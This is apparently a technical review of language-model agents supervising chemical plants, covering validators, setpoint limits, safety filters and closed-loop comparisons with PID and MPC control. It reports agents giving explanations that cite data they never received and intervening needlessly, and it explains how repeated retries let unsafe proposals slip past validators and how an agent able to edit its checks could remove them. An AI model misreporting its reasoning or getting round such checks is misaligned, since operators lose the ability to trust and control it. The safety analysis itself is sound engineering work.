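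The same researchers, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), later tested a real simulation step in *OperAItor*. They built a simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column, and injected faults such as failed pumps and lost cooling. A digital twin simulates the effects of each proposal 30 minutes ahead. To pass in full, a proposal must bring the plant back to acceptable conditions for at least two minutes without crossing a protective limit or raising a new high-priority alarm. In one series of runs, the first proposal passed this test in only 3 percent of decisions. If no proposal passes, the program may apply the one with the best simulated outcome, provided it is better than doing nothing.

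Two conditions made this test easier than one on a real plant. The twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current state, so it had none of the mismatches found in models of real plants. The researchers also paused the simulated plant while the agent and the twin worked. With GPT-5 nano and the twin, a decision took about two minutes on average in the later series of runs, and the tank at 360 K would have passed its limit long before that.

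### Checking the proposal against the plant's drawings

A piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) shows a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments, each with an identifying tag. Software can store the diagram as a graph of items and their connections, and check an agent's proposal against it within moments.

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a four-layer system built around such a graph. Software first turns control system readings, measurement histories, diagrams and operating procedures into text. The language model works only in a monitoring layer, where it reads this text and proposes actions. Fixed code in separate layers then verifies the proposals and executes the ones that pass, so the model cannot control the equipment directly.

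The verification code asks four questions about each proposal:

- Does the tag exist on the diagram?
- Is it something the control system can move, such as a valve, rather than a sensor?
- Does the action agree with the valve's fail state, the position it takes when it loses air or power?
- What lies downstream of the equipment?

It also compares the proposal with a list of forbidden actions written for each scenario.

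Schall tested the system on five synthetic scenarios, three from the Tennessee Eastman process and two involving a reactor and a dryer. In 50 runs, the language model proposed unsafe actions 10 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. The validator caught every invalid proposal of the kinds it covers. Schall also tested the validator on 43 proposals written with deliberate errors, and it caught all the faults of those kinds.

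A proposal is "covered" if it contradicts the diagram or appears on the forbidden list. The code's design comes close to guaranteeing a perfect score in these categories, since looking up a missing tag always fails. The score doesn't measure whether the checks catch a permitted action of the wrong size, an action at the wrong time, a wrong diagnosis, or several acceptable actions that cause harm together. It also depends on the diagram matching the plant and on someone having thought of each forbidden action.

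The coolant proposal falls into this gap. The coolant controller exists, the software can change its setpoint, the coolant flows to the tank's jacket as the diagram shows, and 300 K is an ordinary value. The proposal passes unless someone has written a rule for this exact state.

In an OperAItor run, the same gap caused harm in a simulated plant. A drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and an agent with no validator lowered the drum's level setpoint. The command named a real controller and a value within its permitted range. But the lower setpoint made the controller withdraw more liquid, and the plant shut down after about 23 minutes instead of the 46 it would have lasted with no agent. A diagram shows which pipes leave a drum but not how fast the drum empties. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on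 a plant's structure, which take little compute and give the same answer every time, from simulation, which is slower but can detect problems that develop over time.

*OperAItor* also includes a rule-based validator that covers more than the diagram. It requires the agent to cite measurements from a trusted record, name the hazard and follow the operating procedure. In an offline test with 20 cases, the validator blocked 12 proposals from a test agent programmed to break the rules. Four would have bypassed a protective function, six lacked the required evidence and two skipped steps of a procedure.

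*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a simpler set of rules for an agent on a real test plant that dries air. All of the agent's commands go through one piece of code, which checks that the tag is on an allowed list, the value is in range and no person has recently written to the plant. The code also limits the size of each step, the total change per hour, the cumulative change and the time between changes. After writing a value, it reads the value back and records the command.

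### Confining the agent to setpoints

No fixed coolant temperature can hold the tank steady at 360 K. Even at 298.1 K, which satisfies the balances, a small disturbance grows. The tank needs a controller that adjusts the coolant continuously, so a better design lets the agent propose only the tank temperature, not the coolant temperature. The agent then cannot send the 300 K coolant setpoint to the plant, because it has no command for doing so. If the agent proposes a tank temperature of 360 K, software checks that the value is within the allowed range, limits how fast the setpoint may move, and passes it to the temperature controller.

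Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, say the field's common principle is to use the language model as a slow supervisor while a fast inner loop with proven properties keeps the process stable. They treat a slow answer from the model as a delay, a failed call as a lost message and a hallucination as a disturbance of limited size, all of which control theory already has methods for. But a hallucination has no natural size limit, so software has to impose one by restricting the range of setpoints. Du and Chan name the lack of formal stability proofs as the main open problem.

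The permitted setpoint range also has to match the controller's tuning, which affects whether a given setpoint is safe. If the coolant responds instantly, a controller that lowers the coolant temperature by 1.2 K for every degree the tank warms is just strong enough at 350 K, where the minimum is 1.14 K per degree. At 360 K the minimum is about 1.6 K per degree, so the same controller would let the tank temperature oscillate more and more widely.

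Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, combined this design with simulation. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the top and bottom of a simulated distillation column, and an MPC system adjusted the flows. Before each change, a program simulated the next 30 minutes and checked the results against nine limits. If the results violated any limit, the program kept the last target it had accepted.

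This gate had two weaknesses. After one disturbance to the feed, the model sometimes treated the disturbed purity as its new target and followed it further from the specification. Without the gate, this happened in six of ten runs at one operating point. The gate let the early steps through because each target was harmless for 30 minutes, although the sequence was dangerous. By the time it blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted, so the gate limited the damage but did not return the column to its specification. A limit on cumulative change, as in *Narrow and Deep*, might have stopped the drift earlier. Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt reduced the failures from six in ten to none, without any change to the gate.

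The other weakness was a target placed exactly on a limit. The target purity for the top product was 99 percent, which was also the gate's upper limit. After some disturbances, the MPC system settled at a purity between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points too high, and the gate counted this as a violation. This limit accounted for 534 of the gate's 590 blocks. In 221 cases, the gate rejected the correct target and replaced it with the same target. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first step because the gate had no earlier target to return to. Rosenthal proposes setting the target slightly inside the limit. The gate was still useful, since 318 of its blocks replaced a wrong target with the right one.

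### Dividing the work by control loop

*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) starts from a method that plants already use to combine simple controllers. When several controllers act on the same valve or fan, a selector passes on only one of their outputs, the smallest if it is a MIN-selector and the largest if it is a MAX-selector. When one controller can use several devices, split-range logic operates them in a fixed order, for example by closing a cooling valve fully before opening a heating valve.

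*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) gives rules for arranging the selectors, using a ventilation fan as the example. Keeping a gas concentration below 1,000 ppm requires a high fan speed and therefore a MAX-selector, while keeping the temperature above 5 °C requires a low speed and a MIN-selector. These limits can conflict on a cold day. Suppose the gas controller sets a minimum speed of 35 percent and the temperature controller sets a maximum of 20 percent. The selector closest to the fan determines the speed, so engineers put the more important limit there. If that is the gas limit, the fan runs at 35 percent.

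Nogueira and Skogestad replace each controller in such a chain with a language-model agent. Each agent receives only the information for its own loop: the variable it controls, the setpoint, its priority and the type of selector. This keeps each task narrow, which the researchers hope will reduce the errors that general models make on specialized problems. An orchestrator then applies the selectors. The rule-based version of the orchestrator settles every conflict the same way, whatever the agents write. Nogueira and Skogestad tested the system by simulating a dairy barn's ventilation over four days of mixed weather. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, a model small enough for a consumer graphics card, and gave a written reason for each decision.

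In the tank, one agent might handle production and ask for coolant at 300 K, while another guards the 365 K limit and asks for 297 K. A MIN-selector passes on the lower request, 297 K, and the production agent cannot overrule it, whatever reasons it gives. But if the guarding agent mistakenly asks for 301 K, the selector passes on 300 K and the tank overheats. The selector determines which request has priority, but doesn't check whether that request is correct. Replacing the guarding agent with an ordinary PID loop would remove that risk, and the production agent could stay.

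Nogueira and Skogestad also tried a version in which Claude was the orchestrator and ran on a slower cycle. With a language model in that role, the way conflicts are resolved is guaranteed only if fixed selectors still act after it.

### Changing the proposal as little as possible

A safety filter does not send the proposal back. It calculates the nearest action that keeps the plant within its limits and applies that one. Du and Chan list a common basis for such filters, the control barrier function, among the main safety tools for language models in control loops. The function h measures the distance to a limit, and is positive while the plant is on the safe side. For the tank, h = 365 − T. At each moment the filter solves this problem:

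minimize (u − u(agent))²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h and u(min) ≤ u ≤ u(max)

Here u is the coolant temperature that the filter applies, u(agent) is the one the agent proposed, and u(min) and u(max) are the lowest and highest coolant temperatures available. The constant α sets how quickly the plant may approach the limit. For the tank, the first condition becomes dT/dt ≤ α·(365 − T), so the permitted rate of warming falls to zero as the tank reaches 365 K.

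With α = 0.5 per minute and the tank at 360 K, the tank may warm by at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 K/min. At the settled concentration of 0.333 mol/L, the reaction releases 3,335 kJ/min. The feed absorbs 239 kJ/min of this, and warming the tank's contents at 2.5 K/min absorbs another 60 kJ/min. The coolant must remove at least the remaining 3,036 kJ/min. It removes 50 kJ/min for each kelvin it is colder than the tank, so it must be at least 60.7 K colder. The filter therefore lowers the agent's proposed coolant temperature from 300 K to about 299.3 K. It would also lower a proposal of 305 K to 299.3 K, but would leave 298 K unchanged.

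The correction is small, but the filter has to recalculate it every second or so. If the coolant stayed at 299.3 K, the tank would still pass 365 K in less than half a minute, because the reaction keeps speeding up. A filter that ran only when the agent made a proposal, every five minutes, would therefore act too late. Repeating the calculation as the tank warms lowers the coolant to about 297 K within a minute, then raises it to 298.5 K, which holds the tank just under the limit. This assumes that the coolant follows its setpoint at once.

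The filter also needs a margin for errors in its model. The earlier estimates for the tank's heat balance gave a standard deviation of 156 kJ/min, enough to change the temperature by 6.5 K/min, which is more than the permitted rise of 2.5 K/min. For 95 percent confidence that the rise stays within this limit, the coolant has to remove another 256 kJ/min (1.64 standard deviations), which requires a coolant temperature of 294.2 K.

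Sometimes the problem has no solution. If the tank reaches 360 K while the concentration is still 0.5 mol/L, the coolant would have to be at 266 K, or −7 °C. If the coldest available coolant is 280 K, the tank warms at 32 K/min even with full cooling, and no coolant setpoint from the agent or the filter can keep it below 365 K. A filter can prevent this only by acting earlier, while the cooling can still hold the tank below that limit. Its designers therefore have to choose a function h that depends on the concentration as well as the temperature.

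### How retries defeat a validator

Reprompting gives an unsafe proposal more chances to pass the validator. Suppose 70 percent of an agent's proposals are unsafe, as in the worst of Schall's scenarios. Assume also that the validator accepts every safe proposal and 5 percent of unsafe ones. With a single attempt, the plant receives an unsafe action in 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5 percent of decisions, a safe one in 30 percent, and none in the other 66.5 percent.

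If the agent retries until something passes, every decision ends in an action. The unsafe share is then:

0.035 / (0.035 + 0.30) = 10.4 percent

The validator is no worse than before, but three times as many unsafe actions now reach the plant. The four-attempt limit in *OperAItor* would reduce the rate of unsafe actions only to 8.4 percent, and about 20 percent of decisions would end with no action.

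If the validator accepts only half of the safe proposals, the unsafe share of accepted proposals rises to 19 percent with unlimited retries. To bring that share down to 0.1 percent while accepting every safe proposal, the validator could miss only about one unsafe proposal in 2,300. Schall's 43 crafted proposals could not establish such a low miss rate. Even if all 43 had been a random sample of faulty proposals, catching every one would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 6.7 percent.

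The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it can overstate or understate the real risk. A useful reason for the rejection makes the next proposal more likely to be safe, as it did for GPT-3.5 on the heater kit. But a model that has misunderstood the fault may make only unsafe proposals. An unsafe action then has an 18.5 percent chance of passing within four attempts, and with unlimited attempts one is certain to pass eventually. The reasons may also lead the agent toward whatever the validator fails to check. In *OperAItor*, an agent can resubmit rejected commands unchanged after correcting the accompanying record. That is sensible if the only problem was a missing citation, but it means the same commands can still reach the plant after a rejection.

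Engineers should therefore set a small, fixed limit on attempts in code and measure the validator's miss rate over whole decisions, including retries. A run of rejections is also a sign that the agent has misread the situation, which is a reason to stop retrying.

A second language model is a poor substitute for fixed checks as a validator. In one *OperAItor* series with GPT-5 nano, the plant shut down in 9 of 20 fault scenarios with no validator, in 11 with a language-model judge, and in 5 with either the digital twin or the evidence and procedure rules. The judge used the same model as the agent, so both could make the same mistake. However, the fixed checks did not consistently do better. In a later series with fewer decisions per fault, three of the four models did about equally well with most validators, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

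### What stays independent, and what happens when nothing passes

A validator may rely on the same sensor readings as the agent. Suppose the tank's thermometer reads 5 K low. The tank is at 360 K, but the agent, the digital twin and the safety filter all work from 355 K. Using the settled concentration for 355 K, the filter would permit coolant up to 301 K, so it would pass the agent's proposal of 300 K unchanged. Only a shutdown system with its own thermometer would detect the overheating. Engineers therefore cannot count a validator that uses the control system's sensors as a separate layer when they multiply failure rates.

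The simulated plant in *OperAItor* has 11 protective interlocks, which act on the true state of the process even when a fault has biased the controllers' measurements. The controllers always calculate their outputs first, the agent's permitted changes then apply on top, and any active interlock overrides both. The agent cannot change the shutdown limits, bypass an interlock, retune a controller or write directly to a valve. In a real plant, the validator would need the same protection from the agent. If the agent could edit the list of allowed tags, the digital twin's parameters or the limit on retries, it could make an error disappear by removing the check that detects it.

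An interlock can signal a vent valve to open, but if the valve has lost most of its capacity, as in one of the simulated faults, the gas still cannot escape fast enough.

Designers also have to decide in advance what the plant does when no proposal passes, and the published systems differ.

| System | What ends the attempts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz, original loop | A preset number of attempts | The safety system overrides the agent |
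| *OperAItor* with rules or a language-model judge | Four rejected proposals | No new command; controllers and interlocks continue |
| *OperAItor* with the digital twin | Four proposals without a full recovery | The best simulated action, if it beats doing nothing |
| Rosenthal | One proposal blocked by the simulation | The last accepted target stays; with none, the run ends |
| Du and Chan's general model | A failed or late call to the language model | The previous value stays in force |

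Most of these fallbacks leave the plant as it was. This is reasonable when the plant is steady and the agent was only trying to improve it, but during a fault, holding the old setpoint can be dangerous. If the tank's coolant was already at 300 K when the validator rejected the agent's proposal, keeping it there takes the tank past its limit in less than half a minute. In *OperAItor*, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a shutdown when no agent acted.

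Fixed code therefore has to choose the fallback based on the plant's condition. In steady operation, the code can keep the last accepted setpoint, provided engineers have entered a tested one before the agent starts. Rosenthal's 50 failed runs had no such setpoint. If the plant is moving toward a limit, the code can switch to a prepared safe state, such as a lower feed rate or full cooling, while there is still time for it to work. For four of the *OperAItor* scenarios, all involving lost condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single permitted action would have kept the plant within its limits. Asking the agent again would only have wasted time, and their reference policy was to stop proposing actions and escalate.

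## Comparing agents with ordinary controllers

Fixed checks can stop many of an agent's mistakes from reaching a plant, but they can't show that the agent is worth using. PID loops and MPC already do much of the same work, faster and more predictably. Researchers use closed-loop tests to find out whether an agent improves on them. In these tests, each action changes the process, and the next decision starts from the changed state.

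### What a fair test needs

The agent and the conventional controller should be tested under the same disturbances and sensor noise. A simulator can replay both exactly, but a laboratory rig can only approximate them.

The conventional controller also has to be well tuned. The cooled tank at 350 K runs away if its controller reacts too weakly, and almost any agent would look good compared with such a controller. Some tests have no conventional controller. For example, the first reprompting experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz had none, although a thermostat does the agent's task without error.

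An agent that supervises other controllers should also be compared with a short program of fixed rules that receives the same measurements and can take the same actions. If the rules perform equally well, the agent's performance is due to the measurements and actions that engineers supplied rather than to the model's reasoning.

Each case needs repeated runs, because a language model can respond differently to the same readings. Even if ten out of ten runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

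If a fallback program has to take over, the run should count as a failure of the agent even when the plant stays safe. Suppose an agent finds an acceptable action in six runs out of ten and a fixed program rescues the other four. The plant stays safe in all ten, but it might have stayed safe with the fixed program alone. Runs that crash also have to stay in the totals. The process should keep running while the model prepares its answer, as a real plant would.

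Five closed-loop studies meet these conditions to very different degrees. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes the control of two small heaters. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a clogged pipe in a set of mixing tanks. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) adds more faults and a stirred-tank reactor. Rosenthal's distillation tests compared the agent with PID and MPC. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process.

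| Study | Process | Conventional comparison | Runs of each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz | Two heaters, real and simulated | PID | One result per model |
| Gill and colleagues | Simulated mixing tanks | None | 1 |
| Vyas and colleagues | Simulated mixing tanks and reactor | None for recovery from faults | 10 |
| Rosenthal | Simulated distillation column | PID and MPC | 10 |
| Alhazmi | Simulated whole plant | Basic control, full control and fixed rules | 3, with different sensor noise |

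### Waiting 34 seconds for an answer

In the heater test, a fan blew constantly on one of the two heaters. The agent had to hold their average temperature at a target by setting each heater's power, up to 0.3 watts. On the real rig, GPT-3.5's mean error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. In a simulation of the rig, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21 degrees.

Vyas and Mercangöz call the agent's performance similar to PID's, which is generous, since its error was a third larger than PID's on the rig and three times as large in the simulation. The simulated result is better evidence because starting temperatures and room conditions varied between trials on the rig. PID's error was also more than three times as large on the rig as in the simulation, so part of the gap between the agent and PID on the rig may come from the varying conditions.

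In the simulation, GPT-4o had an error of 0.82, GPT-4o mini 1.29, and two small Llama 3 models that ran on a local graphics card 1.88 and 2.12. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-3.5. All of these models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate a 2026 model would be.

The agents were also slow. On the rig, they took an average of 34 seconds to settle on an action, and up to 73, compared with an average of 12 seconds in the simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the difference to the heaters, which stayed on while the model was working. By the time the software checked a proposal, the temperatures had moved away from the expected values, which led to more reprompting and a longer wait. They avoided this in the simulation by pausing the process for 30 seconds at each decision.

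A delay of that length would rule out direct control of the cooled tank at 350 K. An error of 0.1 K there grows to 0.5 K in 34 seconds and to 3 K in 73 seconds. A controller that lowers the coolant temperature in proportion to the warming can hold the tank only if the total delay, from the measurement to the arrival of colder coolant, is less than about nine seconds, however strongly it reacts. A controller that predicts future temperatures can tolerate a longer delay, but any error in its starting measurement also grows fivefold in 34 seconds.

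The same delay matters much less if the agent only chooses setpoints and a fast controller holds them. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the reactor reached its pressure limit about four hours after the disturbance began. The study allows three minutes for each decision to take effect, about 1 percent of that time.

The language models were also poor at predicting temperatures. In one example, the predicted temperature of a heater rose by 3.7 K between the third second and the thirtieth, while the correct rise was 0.5 K, and ended 3.3 K too high. The error came from ignoring heat losses. The heater weighs 4 grams and needs 2 joules to warm by 1 K, so the predicted rise corresponds to about 0.28 watts of heating with no losses. At that temperature the heater was losing about 0.24 watts to the room. The prompt listed the values needed to calculate these losses, with a note that the full energy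 balance includes them, but the model sometimes left them out.

Adding an external predictor did not reliably improve GPT-4o's control of a small greenhouse in *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025). GPT-4o ran the heater and fan either alone, with a database of past runs, or with a predictor that simulated each candidate action. Alone, it followed the target temperature reasonably well. The predictors changed how it used the heater but did not consistently reduce the error. Rasheed and colleagues compared these versions only with one another and left the comparison with MPC to a separate article.

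In one greenhouse run, the database query failed. The air was at 28.4 °C, the target was 31 °C, and the surrounding room was at 22.6 °C. The model set the heater to 75 percent and switched on the fan, which is the main means of cooling. Its explanation cited historical data it had not received.

### Recovering from a fault

Choosing a response to a fault is slower than holding a temperature, and it draws more on a language model's training text. Gill and colleagues simulated a mixing system in which a pump moves liquid from three tanks into a fourth. When a pipe clogs, the agent should raise the pump's power.

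GPT-4o chose all 15 expected actions when the prompt described the plant in plain text. It chose 14 when the prompt used engineering diagrams and 12 when it used the simulator's source code. GPT-4o mini chose 13, 13 and 12, respectively. All 11 actions that the models missed involved the pump, the only equipment that had to respond to the clog, so the scores overstate the models' performance.

An ordinary flow controller would raise the pump's speed as soon as the flow fell, without identifying the fault, but the study doesn't compare the agent with one. Gill and colleagues also turned off the model's random sampling instead of repeating the runs. That removes one source of variation, but it doesn't show what the model would do with slightly different readings. If the agent used up its retries, the program applied the agent's last action anyway, although the researchers' general design hands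 control to a safety system at that point.

The later study corrected several of these weaknesses. Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with each of two small models, and counted a run as a failure if the fixed fallback had to take over. Their stirred tank has three PID loops, for feed flow, liquid level and temperature. After a fault, the agent proposes new setpoints for all three, and a simulation tests them before they take effect. The agent can retry up to five times.

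| Fault in the stirred tank | Model | Successful runs | Recovery after retries (%) | Mean time per run (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouled cooling surface | GPT-4.1 mini | 8 of 10 | 43 | 50.5 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 9 of 10 | 50 | 42.7 |
| Weakened outlet pump | GPT-4.1 mini | 10 of 10 | No retries needed | 51.1 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 10 of 10 | No retries needed | 36.8 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | GPT-4.1 mini | 10 of 10 | 100 | 54.0 |
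| | GPT-4o mini | 4 of 10 | 0 | 50.5 |

GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o mini in 23. The stuck valve accounts for the difference, which is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 mini needed about two retries to find setpoints that worked, while GPT-4o mini never recovered after its first proposal failed. The 43 percent recovery rate for GPT-4.1 mini is doubtful, because the study defines it as a share of the runs that needed retries, and no whole number of runs gives 43 percent with only two failures.

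In the mixing tanks, GPT-4.1 mini recovered from all five faults every time. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs that the study lists by fault, though the study gives the total as 51 of 60. Half of its runs with a weakened main pump failed. One agent had correctly chosen a route that bypassed the pump, but a second agent switched the pump on as well.

The monitoring software identified the fault for the agents, and the simulator that tested their proposals already contained that fault. Vyas and colleagues point out that a simulator can't test a response to a fault that nobody has modeled. For the fouled surface, the agent reduced the feed until the remaining cooling was sufficient. Engineers can build the same response into a conventional override that cuts the feed when the cooling valve is fully open. The study didn't compare the agent with such an override, so it shows that a small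 model can find workable setpoints within a minute, but not that a plant needs one.

### Reaching a specification and holding it

Rosenthal compared agents with ordinary controllers, which the fault studies did not do. Rosenthal ran the simulated distillation column under PID alone, under MPC alone, with an agent choosing purity targets for the MPC system, and with the same agent behind a gate. The main model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tests covered 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition that differed from the normal ones. Rosenthal scored each run by multiplying the size of the purity error by how long it lasted.

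Some runs started with the products off specification, and the controller had to bring them to the required purity, which stayed fixed throughout. The agent did better than MPC in these runs, with a 95th-percentile error of 58.6 compared with 162.1. This MPC system uses a linear approximation of the column that becomes unreliable far from the conditions for which engineers derived it, whereas an agent can choose intermediate targets.

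About 416 of the agent's 800 runs of this kind failed, which weakens that result. If the error figures leave out failed runs, as Rosenthal's averages for the gate do, they are biased in the agent's favor. The comparison also left out nonlinear MPC and linear MPC that switches between models as conditions change, both standard remedies for a poor linear approximation.

Other runs started on specification, and then the feed changed. MPC did far better than the agent in these runs, with a 95th-percentile error of 0.38 compared with 3.90. A smaller test at the column's normal operating point also included PID.

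| Change in the feed | PID | MPC | Agent with MPC | Agent with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow up 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
| Flow down 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
| Share of the lighter component up 10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Share of the lighter component down 10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

Using the agent to adjust the setpoints of the PID loops made the error roughly two to eight times as large as with PID alone. Leaving the setpoints fixed would have worked better than using the agent to avoid the cost of an MPC system.

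In the third row, the agent has a lower error than MPC (0.004 against 0.012), but its decisions can't explain the difference. In the gated runs for that case, the agent proposed the normal specification at every step, and the ungated runs had exactly the same error. The MPC layer alone therefore determined the error in both. The difference probably reflects how the MPC baseline was set up, so small differences in this table deserve little weight.

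The gate's effect at the normal operating point supports the same reading. The purity specification sat exactly on a safety limit, so when feed flow dropped by 20 percent, the gate blocked 11 of the agent's 12 proposals in every run and held the normal specification instead. The error fell from 0.198 to 0.061 because the gate had overridden the agent.

The tenfold deficit is partly due to a poorly worded prompt. The clarifying instruction that stopped the agent from following disturbed purities also cut the median error at the worst operating point from 6.40 to 0.126. With that instruction, the agent held the specification for the full hour in all ten runs. Rosenthal had committed in advance to using the original prompt for the main results and did not repeat the full comparison with MPC. The corrected agent might come close to MPC at rejecting disturbances, but it would do so by leaving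 the target unchanged.

Results also depended on the language model. With Nemotron-3-Super, the error in rejecting disturbances was 1.7 to 2 times that of MPC, but only 33 of the 800 runs that started outside specification finished. Nemotron-3-Ultra and GLM-5.2 could not reliably produce proposals in the required format.

### A whole plant against its full control system

In the Tennessee Eastman process, a recycle stream connects the reactor to the separation equipment, so a change in one vessel can upset another hours later. Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios of 48 simulated hours, each with three sets of sensor noise. In five, the plant's basic loops were enough on their own, and the right decision was to do nothing. In five "safety-gap" scenarios, the basic loops failed but the full control system did not. The remaining three required a product grade that the basic loops could not reach.

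Besides the basic loops, the full system has composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, and overrides, which cut production as the pressure nears its limit. Alhazmi started the agents with both switched off, because plants often run with analyzers out of service or advanced loops in manual. An agent could switch them on, adjust nine setpoints, start a prepared procedure such as a production cut, shut the plant down or do nothing. A program with nine fixed rules had the same options and information.

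| Supervisor | Runs without a trip (of 39) | Needless interventions (of 15) | Correct final diagnoses (of 39) | Mean production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops only | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine fixed rules | 39 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
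| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

With the basic loops alone, the reactor tripped its pressure interlock in all 15 safety-gap runs. Sonnet 5 at high effort, the study's main model, prevented every trip, but so did full conventional control and the nine rules.

Much of the agents' success probably came from switching on overrides that engineers had already designed. Alhazmi tested single fixed responses in a separate set of scenarios without language models. Switching on the overrides at the first opportunity kept the plant running in all five families of disturbance.

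In the safety-gap runs, the main model kept the average peak pressure at 2,774 kPa, compared with 2,797 kPa under full control and a limit of 3,000 kPa. The agent achieved this small gain with about 19 percent less feed, and over all 39 runs the plant made 11 percent less product than under full control. A manager could get a similar margin from the conventional system by lowering the production target.

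The models were much better than the rules at finding the cause of a problem. Sonnet 5 at high effort ended with the correct diagnosis in 26 runs, compared with three for the rules, and it reached a correct answer and kept it in 22. But its first diagnosis was correct in only ten runs, so an operator who read only its first explanation would usually have been misled.

The agents' performance also depended on how engineers presented the data. At first the summary listed the requested and measured product grades but not the difference between them. In one scenario the main model took no action and left the product 13.6 percentage points off grade. Once the summary included the difference, the model switched on the trims and the error fell to 0.2 points.

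Three of the 156 runs with a language model ended in a trip, all because of the liquid level in the stripper, the vessel that removes leftover reactants from the product:

- Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook a change in feed composition for a sticking valve. It changed the levels of several vessels before switching on the trims, and the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours.
- GLM-5.2 took five actions in a scenario that needed none. Together they set off a slow oscillation that drained the stripper after 16.5 hours.
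- GLM-5.2 diagnosed another disturbance correctly, then changed its diagnosis half an hour later to a feed loss that had not happened. Its new setpoints overfilled the stripper after 22 hours.

Every action the plant carried out in these runs had passed a simulation of the next six hours. The harm came from several acceptable actions in a row and took longer than six hours to appear. The checks had rejected only three of the main model's 468 proposals, and removing the checks did not change the number of trips for that model.

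Alhazmi warns against drawing strong conclusions from the differences between models, because each model had only one run per combination of scenario and sensor noise. The advantage of high effort over low, for example, is based on a single pair of runs. Even 15 safety-gap runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18 percent, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs cover only five scenarios.

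### Deciding when to act

The agents' most consistent fault was intervening when the plant needed no help. In Alhazmi's study they intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the basic loops would have been enough, even though they had been instructed to leave such disturbances alone and had a forecast of the next six hours without intervention. Rosenthal's agent had the same weakness at the column's normal operating point.

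Only one of those 40 interventions led to a trip, but ordinary disturbances are far more common than dangerous ones. If a plant has 100 harmless disturbances for every dangerous one, a rate of one trip in 60 runs means the agents would cause between one and two trips for each one they prevented. A single trip is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, and Sonnet 5 caused none in these scenarios. Still, a test made up mostly of emergencies will overstate an agent's value.

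Both researchers would therefore restrict when the agent may act. Rosenthal suggests leaving MPC in charge and calling on the agent only when the column is far from its normal conditions. Alhazmi proposes a fixed rule that blocks the agent whenever the plant is forecast to stay within its limits and on target without help. In a trial on only four scenarios, a cautious version of this rule removed much of the autonomy that made the agent attractive, cutting the share of time the system ran without handing over to an operator from 100 to 41 percent.

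The tests support using agents for occasional tasks that leave time to check their answers. Agents can suggest the cause of an unusual disturbance, notice that someone has left a useful control switched off, or propose a way back from conditions where a linear model fails. They are a poor choice for holding a steady plant at its setpoint, because conventional controllers do this better and need almost no computation per decision.

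Agents can also improve a controller without running in the control loop. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) uses a language model to adjust the settings of PID controllers for processes with long delays, and tests each change in closed loop. The tuned controller runs without the model, so the model's response time doesn't limit it.

### What simulators and small rigs leave out

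In simulated plants, several of these agents had information that no operator has. In Alhazmi's study, the forecasts started from the exact values of all 50 variables that describe the plant and included the disturbance in progress. A real system has to estimate those values from noisy sensors, without being given the disturbance. Alhazmi chose this setup so that poor predictions could not explain the agents' mistakes. This makes the failures more convincing, but it also weakens the evidence from the successes.

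None of the Tennessee Eastman scenarios included a broken sensor or a stuck valve, although such faults are common in plants and would mislead both the agent and its checks. The simulations also leave out an operator changing a setpoint at the same moment as the agent acts, a drawing that no longer matches the pipes, and a network failure between the plant and a model running in the cloud. The heater rig has real sensors and delays, but it has no chemical reaction, and each heater uses at most 0.3 watts, so a wrong decision does no harm.

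None of the five studies compared the agent with human operators, even though operators, not MPC, handle most abnormal situations today. An agent that misdiagnoses a third of disturbances might still do better than a tired operator facing dozens of alarms. All five studies also predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may diagnose better and show more restraint.

The main model's 39 runs add up to 78 days of simulated operation, which is little testing by the standards of process safety. According to the Purdue University training, a control loop fails about once in ten years. Researchers would need about 30 years of operation without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails no more often.

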